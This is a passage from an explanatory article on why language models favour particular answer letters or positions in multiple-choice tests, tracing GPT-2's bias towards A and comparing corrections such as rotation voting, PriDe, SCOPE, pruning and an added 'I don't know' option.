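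Small models don't necessarily have weak binding. The blog post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* describes a test in which a model only had to pick the option that was a given word. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters got every question right, whether the question came before or after the options. The smaller Chinchilla models had failed a similar test. Weak binding therefore explains older models better than recent ones, at least on simple questions.

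T0-3B could have had this problem too. Only 14 of its multiple-choice templates had letters as targets, so it had less training on letters than on option texts. That might have made its letter answers unreliable, but it wouldn't explain why they favoured C.

### Tracing GPT-2's preference for A

Li and Gao looked for the parts of GPT-2 that make it answer A. They tested its four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using only questions whose correct answer was not A. The table shows how often each version chose A.

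| Version | Identify a person in a sentence (2 options) | Logical deduction (3 options) | Choose a later year (4 options) | ARC (4 options) | CommonsenseQA (5 options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45.5% | 63.0% | 32.1% | 54.6% | 34.8% |
| Medium | 97.4% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 91.6% | 81.5% |
| Large | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| XL | 85.8% | 17.0% | 98.0% | 69.9% | 97.7% |

GPT-2's preference for A also appeared when the questions consisted of random characters or random words, especially in the two largest versions, so misinterpreted questions can't be its only cause.

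Li and Gao used a method called the logit lens to find the source of the bias. A model converts its final internal activity into a score for each token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to activity in the middle of the model to show which tokens each component pushes towards. Li and Gao compared the push towards A with the push towards the correct letter at each layer.

The largest differences were in late feed-forward layers. These layers contain many value vectors, which are stored patterns that each raise the scores of certain tokens when active. In GPT-2 Large, one vector stood out on all five tests. The tokens it raised most included "A", "An" and "Aires". A vector in GPT-2 Medium mainly raised "a", "an", "another" and "something".

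The researchers selected vectors that favoured A, so A's presence among the vectors' top tokens is unsurprising. But many of the other top tokens are articles or similar words, so these vectors may normally help GPT-2 continue ordinary sentences and favour A in a quiz as a side effect. This fits the token-frequency explanation.

Li and Gao then edited the vectors. If v is a vector and W contains the direction that raises a given token's score, the new vector is

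v − W(A) + 8 · W(correct letter).

On the questions that GPT-2 Large had wrongly answered with A, editing the one vector raised accuracy to at least 96.7% in every test. In GPT-2 Medium, a similar edit raised accuracy to 99.4% on the two-option test but only to about 27% on CommonsenseQA.

The formula seems to add the direction of whichever letter is correct, so the edit itself supplies the answer. These accuracies therefore don't show that GPT-2 could answer the questions without the edit. The experiment does show that a single vector can control which letter the model gives. A fairer test of the cause would only remove the push towards A and then record which letters GPT-2 gives.

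The researchers also changed attention heads by swapping their attention to A with their attention to the correct letter. In GPT-2 Medium, this worked for more than 90% of questions on the two-option test, but for 28% or fewer on the other tests. The feed-forward layers therefore seem to matter more than attention heads in GPT-2, whereas Yang and colleagues traced the bias in the models they studied to attention heads.

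#### Why the location doesn't reveal the source

Finding the vector that favours A doesn't show which training text produced it. GPT-2 could have learned it from the article "a", from online quizzes, or from lists that start with A, and any of these might have produced a vector that raises A's score after "Answer:". Training changes all of a model's weights together, and the finished weights don't record which texts changed them.

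Researchers would have to change the training data to find the source of the bias. They could train two copies of the smallest GPT-2, one of them on data without any quizzes, and check whether both favour A. *Order Matters* also says that finding the root cause of order sensitivity will require a thorough study of the training data.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the predictions of the four explanations for a model like T0-3B, assuming that test writers favour the middle positions. "Never tuned" means trained only on general text.

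| Explanation | C compared with A and B | E after options A to D | Harder questions | Models never tuned on multiple-choice data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer counts in tuning | All three level | Rarer than D, and almost absent if the model uses the options | More bias | No bias from this source |
| Uneven answer keys | B and C above A, with B at least level with C | Rare, because E is an outer position | More bias | Possible, if general text includes unbalanced exams |
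| Token frequency | A first | No particular reason to expect it | More bias | Bias towards A |
| Weak binding | No prediction | Possible, if the model also loses track of which letters are on offer | More bias, but also bias on questions it can answer | Strong bias, in a direction set by something else |

None of these explanations predicts that C will beat both A and B. Uneven answer keys come closest, but they should favour B about as much as C. An unusual excess of C in particular training datasets would explain this, as would a third-position preference that T0-3B picked up in some other way, but either explanation would need its own evidence.

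Weak binding alone also doesn't explain why a model would answer E. It might explain why the model misses that the list stopped at D, but not why it ranks E above letters that were in the list.

Harder questions should increase the bias under every explanation, so finding that T0-3B favoured C mostly on difficult passages would not identify the cause. Very easy questions would be more useful, because if T0-3B could pick the right option's text but not its letter, weak binding between letters and options would be part of the problem.

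Models without multiple-choice tuning can also prefer particular letters, which counts against answer counts as a general explanation. GPT-2, trained only on general text, strongly favoured A, while Falcon-40B scored highest when C was correct, before any instruction tuning. In the census survey test, base models preferred A about as strongly as instruction-tuned ones did, but *RBCorr* reports that tuned models were usually more even.

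Researchers could make the same comparison for T0-3B by giving the RACE questions to the model that BigScience started from and recording the probability it assigns to each letter from A to E. If C and E already stood out before instruction tuning, the mixture of datasets would not be needed to explain why. If they stood out only afterwards, something in the tuning would be the cause, though not necessarily the answer counts.

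## Corrections and what they show about the cause

Researchers can reduce letter and position bias without knowing where it came from. The easiest method to try is warning the model. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them "fairly and without bias". Its recall deviation on MMLU rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the deviation only to 4.5. Other methods reorder the options, adjust the probabilities, or change the model or the question.

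### Reordering and voting

If a model leans towards C, a researcher can ask the same question several times with a different option at C each time, then combine the answers by content rather than by letter. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations put every option at every letter once. Eight options have 40,320 possible orders but need only eight rotations.

The table shows an invented model answering the question about the Earth's core. The model's letter prior is twice as high for C as for each of the other letters.

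| Options at A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basalt, iron, magma, quartz | 0.143 | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.143 | C (magma) |
| quartz, basalt, iron, magma | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.583 | 0.167 | C (iron) |
| magma, quartz, basalt, iron | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.350 | D (iron) |
| iron, magma, quartz, basalt | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.150 | A (iron) |

Iron gets three of the four votes. The researcher can also average each option's probability over the four rows, which gives iron 0.40, magma 0.24, and basalt and quartz 0.18 each. The original order alone would have given the wrong answer, magma.

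Zheng and colleagues averaged over rotations for their 20 models. On CommonsenseQA, this took five times the usual computation, reduced the mean recall deviation from 13.2 to 2.0 points and raised accuracy by 7.9 points. On ARC, it took four times the usual computation, reduced the deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. Other sets of four orders worked about as well, as long as each option appeared at each letter once. The three-order vote in PageRecall took less computation, but three orders cannot put each of four options at every letter.

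These gains show that the models' answers depended on how the options were presented, but not whether letters or positions were responsible, because averaging cancels the effects of both. Averaging also smooths out random variation between answers.

Guda and colleagues point to the signals that encode each token's position in the prompt. Moving an option changes these signals, which can change the model's probabilities. This explains how order can affect an answer, but not why a model would favour the third position over the second.

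#### Cached voting

A vote over all 24 orders repeats a lot of work, because the question itself never changes. Guda and colleagues have the model process the question and any accompanying passage once, store the intermediate results, and reuse them for every order. They call this BaQCKV. If the question and passage have q tokens, the options have o tokens, and there are k orders, the number of tokens to process falls from k(q + o) to q + ko. The share saved is

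(k − 1)q / [k(q + o)].

With 60 tokens of question, 40 tokens of options and 24 orders of the options, the total falls from 2,400 tokens to 1,020, a saving of 57.5%. The saving cannot exceed the question's share of the prompt, which is 60% here, so the method helps most when a long passage comes before the options.

In tests of three models with about 3 billion parameters on four datasets, caching cut token use by 36% to 55% and running time by 84% to 95%. On the four-option tests, a full vote still used about 11 to 15 times as many tokens as asking once.

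Voting raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Phi-2 on ARC, where accuracy fell from 55.2% to 45.5%. The gains on medical exam questions were only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The largest gains were on QASC, but they are uncertain because the study gives two starting accuracies for Phi-2 there, 63.0% and 15.8%.

The study also reports that voting reduced its bias measure, the variance of each option's probability across orders, to zero. This follows from the method and isn't an experimental finding, because an average over all 24 orders of four options is the same whichever order the question arrived in. QASC questions, however, have eight options, and the researchers used at most 24 of the 40,320 possible orders, so a different selection could give a different answer.

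#### Training a model to be consistent

Guda and colleagues also fine-tuned the models so that they would need to answer only once. Their method, LoRA-1, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, which a user can attach just for multiple-choice questions. It doesn't need the correct answers. The training penalty has two parts:

- **Variance.** The penalty grows when an option's log-probability changes with the order.
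- **Entropy.** The penalty also grows when the model spreads its probability evenly. Without this part, the model could reach zero variance by giving all four options 25% every time.

A training run cost $6 to $9. On average, the variance measure fell by 59% and the fluctuation rate by 53%, but the recall deviation fell by only 8%. The training therefore made the models' answers more stable but did little to reduce their bias toward particular option numbers, which this study used in place of letters. These averages may be unreliable, because the study reports two different accuracies for the fine-tuned Phi-2 on ARC, 55.9% and 75.5%.

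Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on ARC, which has four options, lowered its accuracy on QASC, which has eight, from 89.5% to 30.1% and raised its recall deviation from 5.5 to 29.5 points. This would be expected if four-option training had made the model less likely to choose options 5 to 8, but the study doesn't report which options the model chose. The effect also varied between models. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 48.9% to 24.0%, while Phi-2's rose from 15.8% to 92.7%.

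### Dividing out the letter prior

Voting repeats every question. PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses a few repeated questions to estimate the model's letter prior and then corrects the rest without repeating them. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two terms:

P(letter) = prior(letter) × content(option at that letter) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The content term stands for how strongly the model believes in an option, and PriDe assumes that it doesn't depend on the order. That is a simplification, since reordering only the wrong options can change a model's answer.

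To estimate the prior, the researcher takes the logarithm of each letter's probability and averages it over the rotations. Every letter has been next to every option once, so the content terms contribute the same amount to each letter's average. Any difference between the averages must come from the prior:

prior(letter) ∝ exp(average of log P(letter) over the rotations).

To estimate the prior, the researcher takes the geometric mean of each column in the table above, which is 0.376 for C and 0.188 for each of the other letters. Scaled to add up to one, these means give a prior of 0.40 for C and 0.20 for each of the others. The researcher repeats this for a small sample of questions, averages the priors, and uses the result for all the remaining questions.

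Suppose the model then answers a new question, asked once, with the probabilities in the table's first row. Its answer is C.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.143 | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.143 |
| Letter prior | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Observed divided by prior | 0.71 | 1.67 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Corrected probability | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

After the correction, the model's answer is B. The division does not use the correct answer, so it would make the same change if C were correct.

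#### How well it works

If the researcher rotates the options in 5% of four-option questions, the full test takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 times the usual computation. The table compares average changes across the 20 models.

| Method | Cost, ARC | Deviation, ARC | Accuracy, ARC | Cost, CommonsenseQA | Deviation, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% rotated | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 | 1.2 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
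| PriDe, 40% rotated | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 | 2.6 | −8.9 | +4.0 |
| All questions rotated | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 | 5 | −11.2 | +7.9 |

With the options rotated on 5% of the questions, PriDe removed about half of the deviation on CommonsenseQA. It improves accuracy much less. The questions in its sample receive a full vote, so when the sample is 40% of the test, the vote alone should account for about 0.4 × 7.9 = 3.2 of the 4.0 points gained. On the remaining questions, which PriDe corrects by division, accuracy rises by only about 1.4 points. The letter prior therefore explains much of the imbalance between letters, but only a small part of the accuracy that voting recovers. Ok and colleagues' comparison fits this, since PriDe reduced the skew but left the flip rate unchanged.

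PriDe usually changed low-confidence answers, and the new answer was typically the model's original second choice. Voting also changed high-confidence answers. Dividing by one average prior can overcorrect a model that has little bias to begin with. For example, it raised Llama 2 70B's deviation on MMLU from 4.1 to 5.7 points.

PriDe also needs probabilities, which GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't provide. Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers. This would make the correction expensive for many commercial models.

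Guda and colleagues report that PriDe nearly tripled their variance measure, but at least one of the underlying figures can't be right. For Qwen2.5-3B on ARC, the measure rose from 0.027 to 0.163, while accuracy stayed at about 80% and hardly varied between option orders. A variance of 0.163 would require the model to switch confidently between options on most questions, which is impossible at 80% accuracy. The researchers may not have rescaled the probabilities after PriDe's division.

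### Estimating a preference without any content

Another way to find a model's preferences is to ask it a question that has no correct answer. In *SCOPE*, each model received 1,000 prompts telling it to pick one of several random strings. The options weren't labeled with letters, so the results measure only a preference for positions.

SCOPE doesn't correct the model's answers. It uses the measured preference to decide where to put the correct option, which means that the researcher must know the correct answer. If the model chooses position i with probability pᵢ, SCOPE puts the correct option there with probability proportional to 1/pᵢ. For a preference of 0.20, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20, the correct option goes to the third place 14.3% of the time and to each other place 28.6% of the time. A model that ignores the content and follows its preference would then be right

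3 × 0.20 × 0.286 + 0.40 × 0.143 ≈ 0.229

of the time. In general, this rate is n / Σ(1/pᵢ) for n options, which is never more than 1/n.

That guarantee is weaker than it seems, because random placement already gives every such model a rate of exactly 1/n, however strong its preference. SCOPE pushes a biased model's rate below 1/n. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, the rate was 0.4%, compared with 25% for a model without a preference. Two models that have the same knowledge could therefore get different scores when they have to guess.

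SCOPE also tries to separate the correct option from the wrong option that most resembles it. With both changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 398 of 500 CommonsenseQA questions correctly in all five repetitions, up from 337. The number of questions it got wrong every time also rose, from 34 to 59. A vote over ten random orders produced about as many consistently correct answers (389) and fewer consistently wrong ones (33). Voting took 400,000 model calls across the whole study, compared with 48,000 for SCOPE and 42,000 for PriDe.

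A preliminary test in the same study looks unreliable. Removing the labels hardly affected Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 84.6% on MMLU, but shuffling the options as well lowered its score to 25.5%. The other three models also fell to chance level. *SCOPE* attributes this to the loss of shortcuts, but a scoring error is more likely, such as an answer key that wasn't updated to match the shuffled options.

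Contentless prompts are an easy way to measure a preference, but the preference may differ when the options have content, as the earlier hate-speech test suggested.

### Changing the model or the question

Choi et al. tried to remove the bias from inside the model. They asked it 32 questions, each with the answer options in every order, and compared its internal activity when it was wrong with its activity when it was right. They call the average difference the bias vector. They then took the matrix that turns the model's final activity into a score for each token and set to zero the rows that interacted most strongly with this vector. For Llama-3-8B they removed 32 rows, about 0.05% of its parameters.

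Their second method, auxiliary option injection, adds the option "I don't know" to the end of the list. The researcher then ignores that option and takes the most probable of the others. It costs only a few extra tokens per question. These are the results on ARC, where a lower divergence means that the model's choices match the distribution of gold letters more closely:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Divergence | Bloomz-7B: accuracy | Divergence | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Divergence |
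|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 0.494 | 43.9% | 0.283 | 67.4% | 0.040 |
| Pruning | 56.7% | 0.302 | 46.8% | 0.191 | 67.2% | 0.040 |
| Extra option | 60.7% | 0.231 | 48.9% | 0.147 | 69.8% | 0.019 |
| Both | 65.3% | 0.124 | 48.8% | 0.088 | 69.5% | 0.019 |

The extra option helped all three models, but pruning did not help Mistral. The gains were similar when the researchers repeated the Llama-3 test with eight random arrangements of the options.

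Pruning requires 24 runs for each of the 32 four-option questions, but only once, and the pruned model takes the same compute to run as the original. However, the change affects everything the model writes. On a summarisation test, removing 32 rows lowered Llama-3's score for word overlap with reference summaries from 20.4 to 16.6. The bias vector also captures anything that differs between right and wrong answers, so the method's success doesn't show that the deleted rows encoded a letter preference.

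It also isn't clear why the extra option works. Choi et al. added it because the bias was stronger in wrong answers, and they thought a way to express uncertainty might help. But Llama-3 reached 63.4% accuracy on ARC even when the extra option was "I know the answer", while the same wording lowered Mistral's accuracy to 11.4%. The extra option might instead absorb a preference for the last place, since Llama-3 favoured D, but this doesn't fit well with the model's score of 67.9% when "I don't know" came first.

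#### A bias that depended on the reading method

In the study, Llama-3 scored 65.7% on ARC with no correction when the researchers let it write an answer and matched the text to the options. Its divergence was 0.007, compared with the 0.124 that remained after both corrections under the probability method. Most of its apparent bias therefore came from how the researchers read the answer.

Their scoring rule may have contributed. For each letter, they added the raw scores of two tokens, one with a leading space and one without. This is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities, so a letter could lose because the model gave an especially low probability to the version it would never write. Adding the probabilities would have avoided this.

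### What happens to unoffered letters

Most of these corrections first discard the letters that aren't offered as options. Voting and PriDe compare only the offered letters. PriDe can't estimate a prior for E from four-option questions, because those questions have no option labeled E. In the five-letter example from the first section, dividing out the prior for A to D would leave E's raw probability at 0.30, and the uncorrected model would still write E.

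The fine-tuning method computes its penalty only from the offered option numbers, so the training doesn't directly discourage an answer of 5 to a four-option question. SCOPE leaves out labels. Pruning edits the matrix that produces every token's score, so it could change the probability of E. Choi et al. didn't measure this because they rescaled the probabilities over the offered options.

On a four-option question, the extra option, "I don't know", takes the letter E, and the researcher then excludes it. If a model like T0-3B ranks E highly, this method makes E an offered letter, and F becomes the first unoffered one. The final answers would look normal, but the model could be just as inclined to answer E as before.

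### Why a successful correction doesn't identify the source

PriDe's results are good evidence that many models have a fairly stable prior. Zheng and colleagues got similar estimates of it from 2% and 20% of the questions. Correcting with a prior estimated from one subject area also reduced the bias in others, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the areas were very different. Choi et al. found that a bias vector from ARC reduced the divergence on CommonsenseQA by 36%, compared with 22% for a vector from CommonsenseQA itself. These results suggest that the bias depends more on the model than on the particular test.

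But PriDe's division depends only on the size of the prior, whatever caused it. A prior of 0.20, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20 for A, B, C and D could come from training questions in which C was correct twice as often as each other letter, from a bias toward the third position, or from a pattern the model learned from ordinary text. The correction would work equally well in each case. Choi et al. write that the root causes "remain poorly understood" and list the role of training data among the open questions.

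The shape of the prior is better evidence about the cause than the success of the correction. The prior in the example puts C ahead of A and B, which differences in answer counts alone can't do. Those differences could produce a prior that falls from A to D, like the pattern in LLaMA-30B's choices, but so could the frequency of "A" in ordinary text.

Researchers could use PriDe to estimate T0-3B's prior and compare it with the one calculated earlier from the answer counts, in which A, B and C are equally likely and D is less likely. A clearly higher value for C would mean that something besides the answer counts influenced the model. A close match would be weaker evidence than retraining with different answer counts, because PriDe's estimate combines the effects of letters and positions, and other causes can also make a model choose D rarely.
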